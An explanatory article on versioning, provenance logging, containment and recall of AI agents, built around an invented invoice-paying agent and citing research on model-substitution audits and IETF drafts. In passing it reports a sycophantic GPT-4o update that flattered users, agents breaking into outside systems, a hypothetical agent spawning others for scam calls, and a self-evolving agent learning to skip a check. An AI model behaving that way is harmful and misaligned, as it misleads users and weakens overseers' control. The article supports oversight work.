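# Tracking, containing and recalling AI agent versions in use

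## What tracking, containing and recalling an AI agent involve

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it carry out tasks over several steps. In an accounts department, it might read a supplier's invoice, match it to an order and send the payment. If a chatbot drafts the same payment, a person still has to send it, whereas an agent that makes a mistake sends the wrong payment itself. Developers also change their agents often, usually without changing the product's name.

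Whoever is responsible for an AI agent has to track, contain and recall it. Tracking means recording which version of the agent took which action. Containing means limiting what a running agent can reach, spend or change, and tightening those limits when something goes wrong. Recalling means taking a faulty version out of use after people have begun to rely on it. These measures are already needed in practice. Agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems in 2026, and in June of that year Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shut down two of its models.

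### What an agent consists of, and who can change it

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent, but they largely agree on its parts. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes an agent as built around a language model, which works out the steps of a task. The other parts are written instructions, a memory of earlier exchanges or documents, tools for acting on other systems, and protocols for communicating with those tools. The framework also includes safety components: access limits, filters, human approvals and logs. An agent version is one fixed combination of everything that shapes the agent's behaviour. Changing the model, adding a line to the instructions or widening the permission on a single tool therefore creates a new version.

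Several organisations usually hold parts of that combination. The developer makes the model or the agent (often two different companies), the deployer puts the agent to use, and the host runs the computers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. One of its cases is HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to make their own agents. HubSpot supplies the platform but cannot foresee every use. OpenAI supplies the models, which the business cannot inspect. The business fills in the instructions and decides which actions need approval.

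The terms for these roles vary between sources. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, uses "provider" for roughly what engineers call the developer. *Article 3* of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its own authority. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "deployer" for an organisation that runs AI systems for users, which covers much of the host's work.

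Any of these parties can change how the product behaves while the others do nothing. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model inside its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began returning to an earlier version on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A deployer can also change how the product behaves by editing the instructions or connecting a new tool, and a host can do so by altering the software that runs the model.

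Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, got worse in the spring of 2026 although its models stayed the same. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to cut waiting times, then reversed the decision on 7 April (The Decoder, *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*). On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, according to Willison (2026). On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt code quality and was removed four days later.

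Each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so Anthropic saw what looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, neither its staff's use nor its tests reproduced the problem. The changes would not have appeared in a log that recorded only the model's name.

IMDA warns that small modifications can cascade as a system grows more complex, and advises organisations to review a system when its model is updated or a tool changes. This works only if somebody notices the update, and *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that ordinary change control misses a model developer's release because it is not a change event inside the deployer's organisation. The paper proposes suspending the agent at once, discarding the old baseline of normal behaviour, and reinstating the agent only after it passes fresh tests. A business that pays its suppliers through the agent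 would then stop paying them whenever the model developer issued a release. PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, has a milder arrangement for an agent system that drafts reports, in which one internal team watches for model changes and handles them through the firm's normal procedure.

### An agent that pays invoices

In an invented example, a software company sells an agent that pays invoices. The company uses another firm's model and rents computers from a third firm. The agent serves 400 business customers and makes 20,000 payments a day. The company then replaces version 12 with version 13 for 40 of the customers, who account for 2,000 payments a day. Version 13 has a new fault that sends 1% of its payments, or 20 a day, to the wrong account. Staff check one in 20 payments by hand, regardless of version.

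The checkers look at 1,000 payments a day. About 100 come from version 13, and on average one of those 100 is wrong. If errors occur at random, there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that the checkers find none in a day. When they do find an error, it is one in 1,000 checked payments, and a supervisor could easily blame it on a supplier's typing mistake.

Suppose, though, that each payment is recorded with the version number of the agent that made it. The same checks then show one error in 100 payments by version 13 and none in 900 by version 12. A single error proves little. But version 13 makes a tenth of the payments, so if the version had nothing to do with the fault, the chance of three errors in a row all coming from version 13 would be one in a thousand.

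### Why a recall depends on the records

Software engineers have long tracked which configuration of a program is running where. This lets them attribute a result to a specific configuration and return to a known state when a change fails, according to the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026). For an agent, that state can include its prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies as well as its code.

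To contain version 13 without stopping other versions, the company must be able to tell which running agents are version 13. Otherwise it has to stop every agent, which halts all 20,000 payments a day instead of 2,000 and cuts off 360 customers whose service was working properly. Even with this information, the means of stopping agents are often imprecise. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied, but no documented stop option for four that act autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or retract the deployment.

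A recall uses both tracking and containment. Containment limits the damage while the company works out what happened, and the records show which customers to contact and which payments to check. Chan and colleagues compare this with the serial numbers on consumer products, which let a manufacturer recall particular items. If version 13 ran for three days, good records would let the company search 6,000 payments for about 60 wrong ones, instead of searching 60,000. If the records are incomplete, a customer missing from the list keeps version 13, and another of that customer's payments goes wrong every two days on average.

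A recall can be no more precise than the records of which version is where. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the same limit for agents that rewrite their own memory or parameters. The affected items include anything the agent derived from the faulty original, and people can repair only those they have found. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that most systems kept no records for tracing such items. When a system without these records acts irreversibly on information that later proves corrupt, its operators have "no bounded set of decisions to repair".

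The case for this order of work rests more on engineering argument than on trials. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers, most of them on agent security, and concluded that recovery has to support attribution, containment, revocation and repair. It also examined ten benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. None tested whether an operator could revoke an agent's capabilities or modelled recovery after an agent had been compromised.

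### Recall, withdrawal, rollback, suspension and shutdown

People use these words loosely, and the differences decide who still has the faulty version at the end of the day.

| Term | What it does | Applied to the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Takes a version already in use out of use, by disabling, replacing or returning it | The 40 customers stop using version 13 |
| Withdrawal | Stops the supply of a version to anyone new | The other 360 never receive version 13; the 40 keep it |
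| Rollback | Puts an earlier version back in place of the current one | The 40 customers return to version 12 |
| Suspension | Stops a version for a time, with a return in view | Version 13 makes no payments until it passes new tests |
| Shutdown | Stops the running agents outright, with or without a replacement | The agent makes no payments for any of the 400 |

The measures overlap. A rollback is one way to carry out a recall, and a shutdown amounts to a recall if the company never restarts the version. Withdrawal alone would leave version 13 misdirecting 20 payments a day. An emergency recall is one that a company has to carry out within hours, usually before it knows the cause. The fallback is whatever takes over the work in the meantime, whether that is version 12, a different system, or clerks who pay the invoices themselves.

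*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a rehearsed rollback procedure over an instruction to restore the old prompt. The older version may also need its matching tool versions and settings, and if the newer version has changed the agent's stored memory, someone has to restore or convert that too. Even a perfect rollback to version 12 does not recover the misdirected payments.

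Some engineers use "rollback" to mean something different. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), rollback means returning a running agent to an earlier point in its task and taking compensating action for anything the agent has already done. Repairing a version's effects in this way is separate from choosing which version runs next. *Always-On Agents* found that rollback was the rarest capability in its survey, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

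Two of the five terms have legal definitions in the EU AI Act. Article 3(16) defines a recall as any measure that aims to achieve the "return to the provider", "taking out of service" or "disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. Article 3(17) defines a withdrawal as a measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from "being made available on the market", which the Act explains elsewhere as commercial supply for distribution or use in the Union. The edition of *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which marks later amendments, marks none in either definition.

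The words about disabling matter most for agents, because a customer of a hosted agent has nothing to send back. If the software company switches off the invoice agent on its own servers, it disables a system made available to deployers, which is a recall under Article 3(16). It is less clear whether disabling version 13 while leaving version 12 running is also a recall. The article defines the recall of an "AI system" without mentioning versions, so it leaves open whether version 13 is a system in its own right or a state of one that remains in service.

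### Hosted agents and copies that others run

The software company in the example can take version 13 out of use from one place, without its customers' help, because every payment passes through computers the company controls. It still owes those customers a fallback. If a developer has published its model's parameters as open weights, anyone can run and alter a copy on their own machines. The developer can take down the download and publish a warning, but it cannot shut down those copies.

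Many products fall between these cases. Seven of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index have open-source agent software, which a customer could run and modify independently. Most of the 30 still send their requests to a closed model, so the model's developer can cut them off by refusing the requests. But many agents depend on the same few models, so a developer that disables a model to stop one faulty agent also stops every sound agent that relies on it.

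When no developer can act, the services an agent uses can still refuse it access. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that begins flooding discussion forums and sending malformed requests. Each service can cancel the agent's access key, but the agent can still try other services. In the invoice case, a bank could refuse payments from a customer's own copy of version 13, but the copy could go on using another bank.

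A request that customers delete their copies would probably still count as a recall under the EU definition even if half of them ignored it, because the definition depends on what a measure aims to achieve. Getting the copies deleted is harder. Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that would let a service report a misbehaving agent to the organisation running it, but left to later work how to issue them for systems that people run themselves. The developer of such a copy therefore often has no list of who has it and no way to turn it off.

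## Give each agent version an identity

A version number helps only if it changes whenever the agent does. In the example, the software company types "13" into its release notes. If an engineer later edits a line of the instructions on the server without changing the number, payments from before and after the edit will have the same label. The company can avoid this by calculating the identifier from the agent's parts instead of choosing it.

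### The manifest and its hash

A manifest is a list of a version's parts, each with its own identifier. A hash function can produce these identifiers by turning a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files give the same string with a sound hash function such as SHA-256. SHA-256 strings are 64 characters long, but the invented ones in this table have four.

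| Part | What the manifest records | Version 12 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer and snapshot name, plus a hash of the parameters where available | b7e2 | b7e2 |
| System prompt | Full text of the standing instructions | a41f | 7c09 |
| Tool definitions | Each tool's description, input format and code | 58d2 | e613 |
| Permissions | Accounts the agent can reach, default payment limit, approval rules | 0c9a | 0c9a |
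| Filters | Checks on what enters and leaves the model | d385 | d385 |
| Retrieval sources | Databases the agent searches, and the search settings | 6f14 | 6f14 |
| Memory | What the agent remembers on its first day | 22b0 | 22b0 |
| Runtime | Software that runs the agent, reasoning level, randomness settings | f97c | f97c |

The company writes out each part in a fixed format and hashes it. It then lists the eight hashes in a fixed order and hashes the list, which gives c20b for version 12 and 91fe for version 13. The format has to be fixed because the same permissions in a different order would produce a different hash. Comparing the two manifests shows that only the system prompt and the tool definitions changed, so the engineers can start looking there for the cause of the misdirected payments.

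Every time the agent starts, its software should calculate the hashes from what it has loaded, because a hash of the files in the release folder shows only what the company meant to run. A start date can't replace the hashes, because two versions often run at once. When Anthropic updated its Claude Research system, it kept the old version running alongside the new one so that agents in the middle of a task could finish, according to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*.

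The model is the weak entry in the manifest. The company never holds the rented model's parameters, so it cannot hash them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that this is true for anyone building on GPT-4, Claude or Gemini. The company can only record the name the developer gives the model.

### Snapshots, aliases and silent updates

That name may refer to a snapshot, which is a model that does not change, or it may be an alias, which the developer can point at a new snapshot at any time. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for rating released agent versions, lists silent model changes among the new kinds of failure that agents bring, along with runs that never end and actions that nobody can undo.

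If the manifest records an alias for the model, the developer could point that alias at a new model on Wednesday without changing any hash. Versions 12 and 13 would then both run on the new model, and if it misread some invoices, both would start making the same mistake. The comparison that exposed version 13 would now show no difference between the versions, and the company would find no cause in its own changes. The only clue would be the date the errors began.

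Pinning the agent to a snapshot prevents this. But when a developer fixes a dangerous flaw, customers on the alias get the fix at once, while pinned customers keep the flaw until they switch. Developers also eventually retire old snapshots. For an agent that moves money, it is safer to pin the model and treat each new snapshot as a candidate for version 14, with its own tests and identifier. If the company has to use an alias and the developer's replies include the name of the underlying snapshot, the company can record that name with each payment.

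Even a pinned snapshot leaves many settings unspecified. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what can change while the model name stays the same, including the precision of the stored parameters, how much text the model takes into account, hidden instructions and how much reasoning the model is allowed. Claude Code's lowered reasoning level was a change of this kind. A manifest should therefore state these settings wherever the developer lets a customer choose them.

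### Which changes make a new version

Any change to a part in the manifest should produce a new identifier automatically. People are poor judges of which edits are harmless, as the Claude Code case showed, but they can still decide how much testing a change needs. The manifest should also include runtime software. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for testing which model a host is serving, points to controlled experiments in which different serving software changed a model's output even though its parameters and settings stayed the same.

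The hash should exclude the contents of business databases. If it included the supplier database, for example, every new supplier would create a new version. The manifest can instead record which database the agent searches and how, while the record of each payment captures what the database contained at the time.

Customers also have their own payment limits and approval rules, so the 40 customers on version 13 do not all run exactly the same agent. Strictly, each combination of release and settings is a separate version. The company can give each copy a two-part identifier, with one hash for the release, such as 91fe, and another for the customer's settings. It can then use the first part to find all 40 copies, or the second to find only those with a particular approval rule.

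### Identifiers for outsiders

A bank that receives a strange payment instruction from an AI agent needs an identifier it can read and report. Chan and colleagues propose attaching an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session and its history. They chose to identify instances because two sessions with the same system can behave differently, for example when an attacker has hijacked one.

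The ID holds an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier has one part that all instances of the system share and another that is unique to the instance. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest these attributes: the system card (the developer's published description of the system), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. In one of their scenarios, an agent starts several others with different hosts and has them make scam calls. Investigators follow the links between the IDs back to the original agent and its user.

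The organisation that runs the system would issue the ID, since it can see when a new session begins, and would send the ID with each request to an outside service. A digital signature would guard against forged IDs. Stopping someone from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent would also require binding the ID to the agent's output.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A user can break the link between two instances by copying text from one session into another, and a host cannot see when a user combines two hosted instances in their own software. A stolen ID could cast blame on an innocent person, so investigators should not rely on IDs alone. The attributes can also be out of date. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. IDs could also reduce privacy, because outsiders could follow one agent's activity across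 many services. The proposal rests on hypothetical cases, and Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, in settings such as large financial transactions.

It also may not distinguish one version of an agent from another. The shared part of the identifier should change when the underlying model changes or a customer trains it further, but the system prompt is only an attribute. Versions 12 and 13 run on the same model, so they could carry the same system identifier. Using the version hash as the shared part would fix this.

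A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. A later paper, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, extends the idea to agents with a conceptual specification called the Agent Bill of Materials. It adds model parameters and training data, prompts and starting memory, and the outside servers that supply tools. The servers are included because they can insert new instructions while the agent is running. The model's name and version are required fields, while a hash of the starting memory is optional.

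*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) focuses on what an agent is authorized to do. An ordinary parts list might show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an external email without approval. *AgentRiskBOM* therefore records the risk level of each tool, which actions need a person's approval, and what the agent's credentials let it access. For the invoice agent, this record would distinguish a release that proposes payments from one that sends them.

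Official standards are less advanced. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They asked what information an agent's identity needs and whether it should be fixed or vary with the task. They also listed existing standards that might serve, such as SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities, and OAuth, which controls what a program may access. These could help a company confirm that a request comes from its invoice agent and determine what the agent may do. The paper does not set an identifier for the agent's version, and the planned project would at first leave out external agents from untrusted sources, the ones a bank would most want to identify.

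The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session announcement. In November 2026 the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments and still gave the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's replacement for "AI".)

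### Testing which model a host is running

All of these schemes assume the model's stated name is correct. But a host can save money by secretly running a smaller model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that this is hard to catch because the customer can't see the parameters or the machines. To check the model, a customer can compare outputs statistically, ask for proof from the hardware, or have someone repeat the computation.

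Mei and colleagues built a statistical test for hosts that replace only some of the answers. The auditor sends ordinary prompts, then runs its own copy of the promised model over the text that comes back. For each response it calculates

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

where s measures how surprising each word or word fragment is to the promised model, H is the surprise the model would expect at that point, and σ² is the variance of that surprise. A high z means the text is unlikely to have come from that model.

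Honest hosts complicate this because they choose different levels of randomness, penalise repetition or add their own instructions. These choices tend to shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore picks the randomness setting that brings the total of the scores closest to zero, then counts the responses that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold, which it sets by simulating honest hosts under 16 to 19 configurations.

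The researchers tried the test on 26 services that they had classed as honest, each offering one of two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any service. If a company audited the service with the highest rate every day, it would get about two false alarms a month. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the answers with answers from other models, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and answer length. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computing.

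The test was worst at detecting substitution by the previous release of the same model. For Qwen3.6-27B, detection at the same rate of substitution was 33% on short answers from one host. On long answers from the developer's platform, detection never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. This matters for aliases, which usually move from one release to the next. However, a silent update would replace every answer, and the study replaced at most a quarter.

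An alarm does not prove substitution either. One service that openly adds its own system prompt triggered the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The test almost never flagged services on short answers when they had rounded their model's parameters to about four bits, a common way to save money.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test, which ranks each answer among answers that the auditor's own copy gives to the same prompt. If the models match, the ranks should spread out evenly. The prompts resemble normal traffic, so a dishonest host cannot pick out the audit and send it to the right model. Mei and colleagues adapted the test and set its threshold themselves. In their comparison, it caught none of the 10% substitutions on short answers.

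Both tests need a copy of the promised model, which the invoice company does not have if it rents a closed one. The company can still save the model's answers to a fixed set of test invoices and rerun the set every day. A shift in the answers would show that something had changed, but not what.

Some processors have a protected area that can sign a statement about the software and data inside it, so hardware attestation does not depend on the style of the output. In the design from *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the protected hardware hashes the model's parameters once at startup and signs the result. A verifier then checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how this can work while the parameters stay secret. Outsiders can inspect the open-source server software, which hashes the parameters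 and adds the hash to the signed evidence. An auditor who has tested the same parameters can then link the test results to the hash.

Comparing full hashes has no statistical false-alarm rate, because the hashes either match or don't. The risk lies in the hardware. Song objects that attestation moves the customer's trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and ties the method to particular processors.

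Checking only part of a model brings back the risk of missing an alteration. *AttestLLM* (2025), a design for models that run on a user's own device, saves time by checking a few randomly chosen layers. Suppose someone has altered one layer of a 32-layer model, and each round checks four layers. Even if the check always detects an altered layer when it examines one, one round has a one-in-eight chance of finding the change, and 20 rounds have a 93% chance. If someone had replaced the whole model, the first round would detect it.

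Recomputation means running the same request again and comparing the results. According to Song, existing methods work when the verifier has the model's parameters, the full input text and the random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices). Customers of a closed model never have all of these, although an auditor with access to the developer's systems might.

*FlashProve-Next*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, Song, proposes a way around this. The host publishes one cryptographic commitment to its parameters, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, which could fill the gap in the manifest's model entry. After each answer, the host produces a proof covering randomly chosen pieces of the computation, and the customer can check it without seeing the parameters. Song reports no false rejections in about 3.8 million calibration checks on five models. But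 at the default setting, a host could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth raises the number of samples per answer from 315 to 2,073. One proof for a very small model took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

### Agents that rewrite their own memory or skills

An agent that saves lessons from its work changes with each lesson, but everything so far assumes that a version stays fixed until someone replaces it. Suppose two customers receive identical copies of version 13 on Monday. By Friday, one copy has stored a note that a supplier has a new bank account. The other has turned a few approved exceptions into a general rule for skipping a check. The two copies now behave differently, but both still report 91fe.

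*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes a self-evolving agent as a sequence of states. Each state consists of the model's parameters, memory, tools and skills, and workflow. Each accepted update turns one state into the next. A release hash identifies only the starting state, as does the optional memory hash in the Agent Bill of Materials.

The company needs a lineage record to identify a later state. For every accepted change, this record would hold the hashes of the states before and after, the change itself, the task or message that prompted it, the person or system that approved it, and the time. Because each entry includes the hash of the previous state, the entries form a chain back to the release. When one copy passes a skill to another, the receiving copy's entry should also name the source. A copy's full identity then consists of the hashes of the release, the customer's settings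 and the copy's latest state.

These records would accumulate quickly. The agent makes an average of 50 payments per customer per day, so if it wrote one note after each payment, the 40 copies of version 13 would produce 2,000 new states a day, too many to test individually. The company could let routine notes through and require tests when the agent creates a rule or a skill. One reason to treat them differently is that, according to the survey, the same content can be harmless in a single conversation, unsafe as a lasting memory and critical once it becomes part of a workflow. The lineage record should therefore show when a piece of information takes on a new role, even if its wording stays the same.

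A company can use hashes to confirm which state a copy was in, but not to restore that state. To restore it, the company also needs to keep the changes themselves and occasional full snapshots of the state. The snapshots will contain customers' data, and if the company later has to delete some of that data, it may no longer be able to reconstruct the states that included it.

If the new tool definition caused the payments to go astray, all 40 copies have the fault and the company must recall every one. If the note about the supplier's bank account was the cause, the company can use the lineage records to find only the copies that stored the note or received something derived from it.

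## Record which version took each action

The software company can use the identifier 91fe to find out exactly what version 13 consists of. But it can explain a misdirected payment only if it stored that identifier with the payment when the agent made it. A provenance record states which version took an action, for whom, on what authority and with what inputs. Most logs hold much less. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) point out in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that a typical log has an entry such as "payment executed", with no clear link to what the user wanted or who approved it.

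### One payment, field by field

Suppose one customer's copy of version 13 pays a paper supplier's invoice for €1,840 on a Tuesday morning. The invoice lists a bank account ending in 2207, but the agent sends the money to one ending in 8850. A full record of the payment, with invented identifiers, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 91fe, customer's settings 3d5a, latest state e08c |
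| Instance | Customer 31's copy, run 8846 |
| Task | Pay invoice 5528 |
| Delegating person | Finance manager, by a standing instruction of 3 March |
| Permission used | Send up to €2,000 per payment from the operating account; expires at 18:00 |
| Inputs | Invoice file (hash 77ab), account ending 2207; supplier database entry, account ending 2207; stored notes read: none |
| Tool call | Send €1,840 to the account ending 8850 |
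| Result | Bank accepted the payment; hash of the bank's reply, c4d9 |
| Time | Call at 10:42:07, reply at 10:42:09 |
| Previous record | 5ac1 |

A supervisor can use the inputs and the tool call to rule out a typing mistake by the supplier, the obvious explanation, because the invoice and the database both gave the right account. The agent had read no stored notes, so a false note about a new bank account can't have misled it. The error arose between reading the invoice and calling the payment tool.

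The record can't always show the cause so clearly. If the agent had read ten notes before paying, the record would list all ten, and engineers would have to rerun the task, leaving out one note at a time, to find out which ones influenced the payment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, separates what influenced an action from what justified it. A false note, for example, can cause a payment without justifying it.

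The permission field has to hold the permission in force at 10:42, because permissions can change while an agent works. A manager might approve a higher limit at 10:30 and withdraw it at 11:00. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a separate record for every such change, with the old and new permissions, what triggered it and the person responsible. An auditor can then work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

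The result should come from the bank's reply, since the agent's own summary could be wrong. *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) describes a proposed format, the Agent Action Capsule, in which a record can list an effect as confirmed only if it includes a hash of the response. The format also calls for a record when a check blocks an action or the action times out. If the company logged only completed payments, it would miss a version that kept attempting unauthorized ones.

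Rampalli's own proposal adds two references to the capsule, one to the permission and one to the source of the information the agent acted on. These cover a case the capsule alone would miss, where the agent carries out a payment correctly but got the idea for it from a tool response the system had marked as untrusted.

### Records that survive delegation

The invoice agent may hand part of its work to a sub-agent that checks bank details, and the sub-agent may consult another firm's agent. No single log then covers the whole job. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, each party records its own part, and three shared items link the records. A trace identifier stays the same throughout the job. A parent identifier points to the event that led to the current one. A delegation chain lists each party involved in order, starting with the person who asked for the work.

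An agent that passes on authority also writes a delegation record, which names the giver, the receiver, the permitted actions and the expiry time. Later parties can add to the chain of records but can't remove or reorder earlier names. In the invoice case, the sub-agent might receive permission to read supplier records until 10:50, but not to pay. If a payment later appeared under its name, an auditor could see at once that the sub-agent had exceeded its authority.

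Kühlewind and Birkholz illustrate the problem with a traveller who asks for a cheap flight. The traveller's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without joined records, the traveller can't tell which of the three agents went wrong, so they don't know whom to ask for a refund.

When an agent logs in as somebody else, the system it logs in to can't record which agent or version acted. If the invoice agent uses the finance manager's password, the bank's records show the manager making every payment. Shared service accounts cause a similar problem. A customer might let the invoice agent, an old payment script and a clerk's spreadsheet all log in as "accounts-payable". The bank then can't tell the three apart, let alone distinguish version 12 of the agent from version 13, so the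 customer has to match the bank's entries to its own logs by time and amount.

In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) propose giving every agent exactly one identifier and short-lived credentials tied to it by a cryptographic key. They call fixed API keys, the long passwords that programs often use, an "antipattern" for agent identity, partly because the keys don't identify who is using them. When an agent acts for a person, the audit trail should record both the person's identity and the agent's. The bank's record would then show that the invoice agent acted for the finance manager, instead of showing the finance manager alone.

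Many services still rely on older kinds of login. Sweeney (2026) raised this on a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, asking Kühlewind and Birkholz for guidance on chains in which one step uses cookies, API keys or a custom session token. A company can continue the chain in its own records past such a step, but the service on the other side may receive only the key or cookie, with nothing to connect the request to the person who started the job.

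### PROV-AGENT and the tracing standards

Engineers already have standards for parts of this record. W3C Trace Context passes a trace identifier from one service to the next. OpenTelemetry is a common format for recording the timed steps of a program, and it has conventions for calls to AI models. W3C PROV is a vocabulary for describing where data came from, with three basic classes: entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible).

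*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C PROV to cover AI agents. The software gives the agent an identifier when its tool server starts. A line of code added to each tool records its inputs and outputs every time it runs. A wrapper around the language model records each prompt and response, along with the model's name, provider and settings. The software links these records into a graph, so a user can trace a bad result back through the tool call and the model's response, to the prompt.

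The researchers demonstrated it on a system for printing metal parts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. An agent using GPT-4o chooses the control settings for each layer, and each decision feeds into the next, so one bad choice can spread through the part. Their graph can show, for example, which later outputs a decision affected. They describe the evaluation as preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

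The *PROV-AGENT* software identifies an agent only by its ID and name, so the invoice company would have to add the release hash to tell versions 12 and 13 apart. The underlying design has room for version information about the model and tools.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) notes that tracing standards such as OpenTelemetry also don't protect records against alteration, and that many commercial monitoring services store records in databases where entries can be changed. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has an interest in the comparison because he develops a competing recorder, which adds signatures, trusted timestamps and an append-only log. Wang and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion, finding few reports of records that reveal tampering among the 71 works they surveyed.

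Agents commonly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and to each other through Agent2Agent (A2A). A common claim is that neither protocol has a provenance header, a standard field that would carry the record with each request, but the evidence for this is indirect. Souza and colleagues found that some MCP-based frameworks record prompts and responses but usually keep them separate from the rest of the workflow. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that W3C Trace Context would need extending to carry identity, delegation and permissions. They suggest new HTTP headers as possible future work, including Audit-Trace-ID, Audit-On-Behalf-Of and Audit-Delegation-Chain.

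This suggests that firms have no agreed header to rely on. MCP or A2A may still have a field that could carry the information, and two firms that communicate over HTTP can always agree on their own extra headers. But a company shouldn't assume that a firm it has no agreement with will read those headers or pass them on.

### The IETF drafts

Most proposals for standard agent records are Internet-Drafts. Individuals can submit these to the IETF without its endorsement, and a draft lapses after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. The drafts by Kühlewind and Birkholz and by Rampalli are individual submissions. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has got further, because an IETF working group adopted it and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means that the group will work on the text, but it may still change a great deal and may never become a standard.

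Two more individual drafts cover the identifiers and the content of the records. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) would require every request to carry an Agent-ID and an Owner-ID that leads to the person or organisation accountable for the agent. Services would refuse any request with an Agent-ID but no Owner-ID. The request, the response, the action and the decision to allow it would each have a separate identifier. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for recording a whole session, including messages, tool calls, results and any reasoning the model exposes.

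Most of these drafts identify an agent without identifying its version. Hood's Agent-ID stays the same for the agent's operational lifetime, so if the company updated its agent in place, versions 12 and 13 would share an ID. Kasselman and colleagues also want a stable identifier. Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample records identify the agent only as "agent-42". Birkholz and colleagues come closest to identifying the version, with fields for the model version and the state of the code, and entries for changes to the system prompt, but an investigator would still have to work out the agent's version from these.

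The company can fill the gap without waiting for a new standard. Kasselman and colleagues allow credentials to carry extra attributes, which could include the release hash. Together, the stable identifier and the hash would show which agent acted and which version it was running.

Progress towards a shared standard has been uneven. In May 2026, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* requested a session on forming a working group for agent auditing. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* record that participants at a separate July session on agent communication supported forming a working group but rejected its proposed initial scope.

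### A hash chain of three records

Anyone who can edit an ordinary log can change the account number in it after a complaint arrives. A hash chain makes such edits visible because each record includes the hash of the previous one. Here are three consecutive records from customer 31, shortened to show only the payment. The second is the misdirected payment.

| Record | Payment | Previous hash | This record's hash |
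|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €620 to account ending 4416 | 0000 | 5ac1 |
| 2 | €1,840 to account ending 8850 | 5ac1 | e93f |
| 3 | €75 to account ending 1093 | e93f | b08e |

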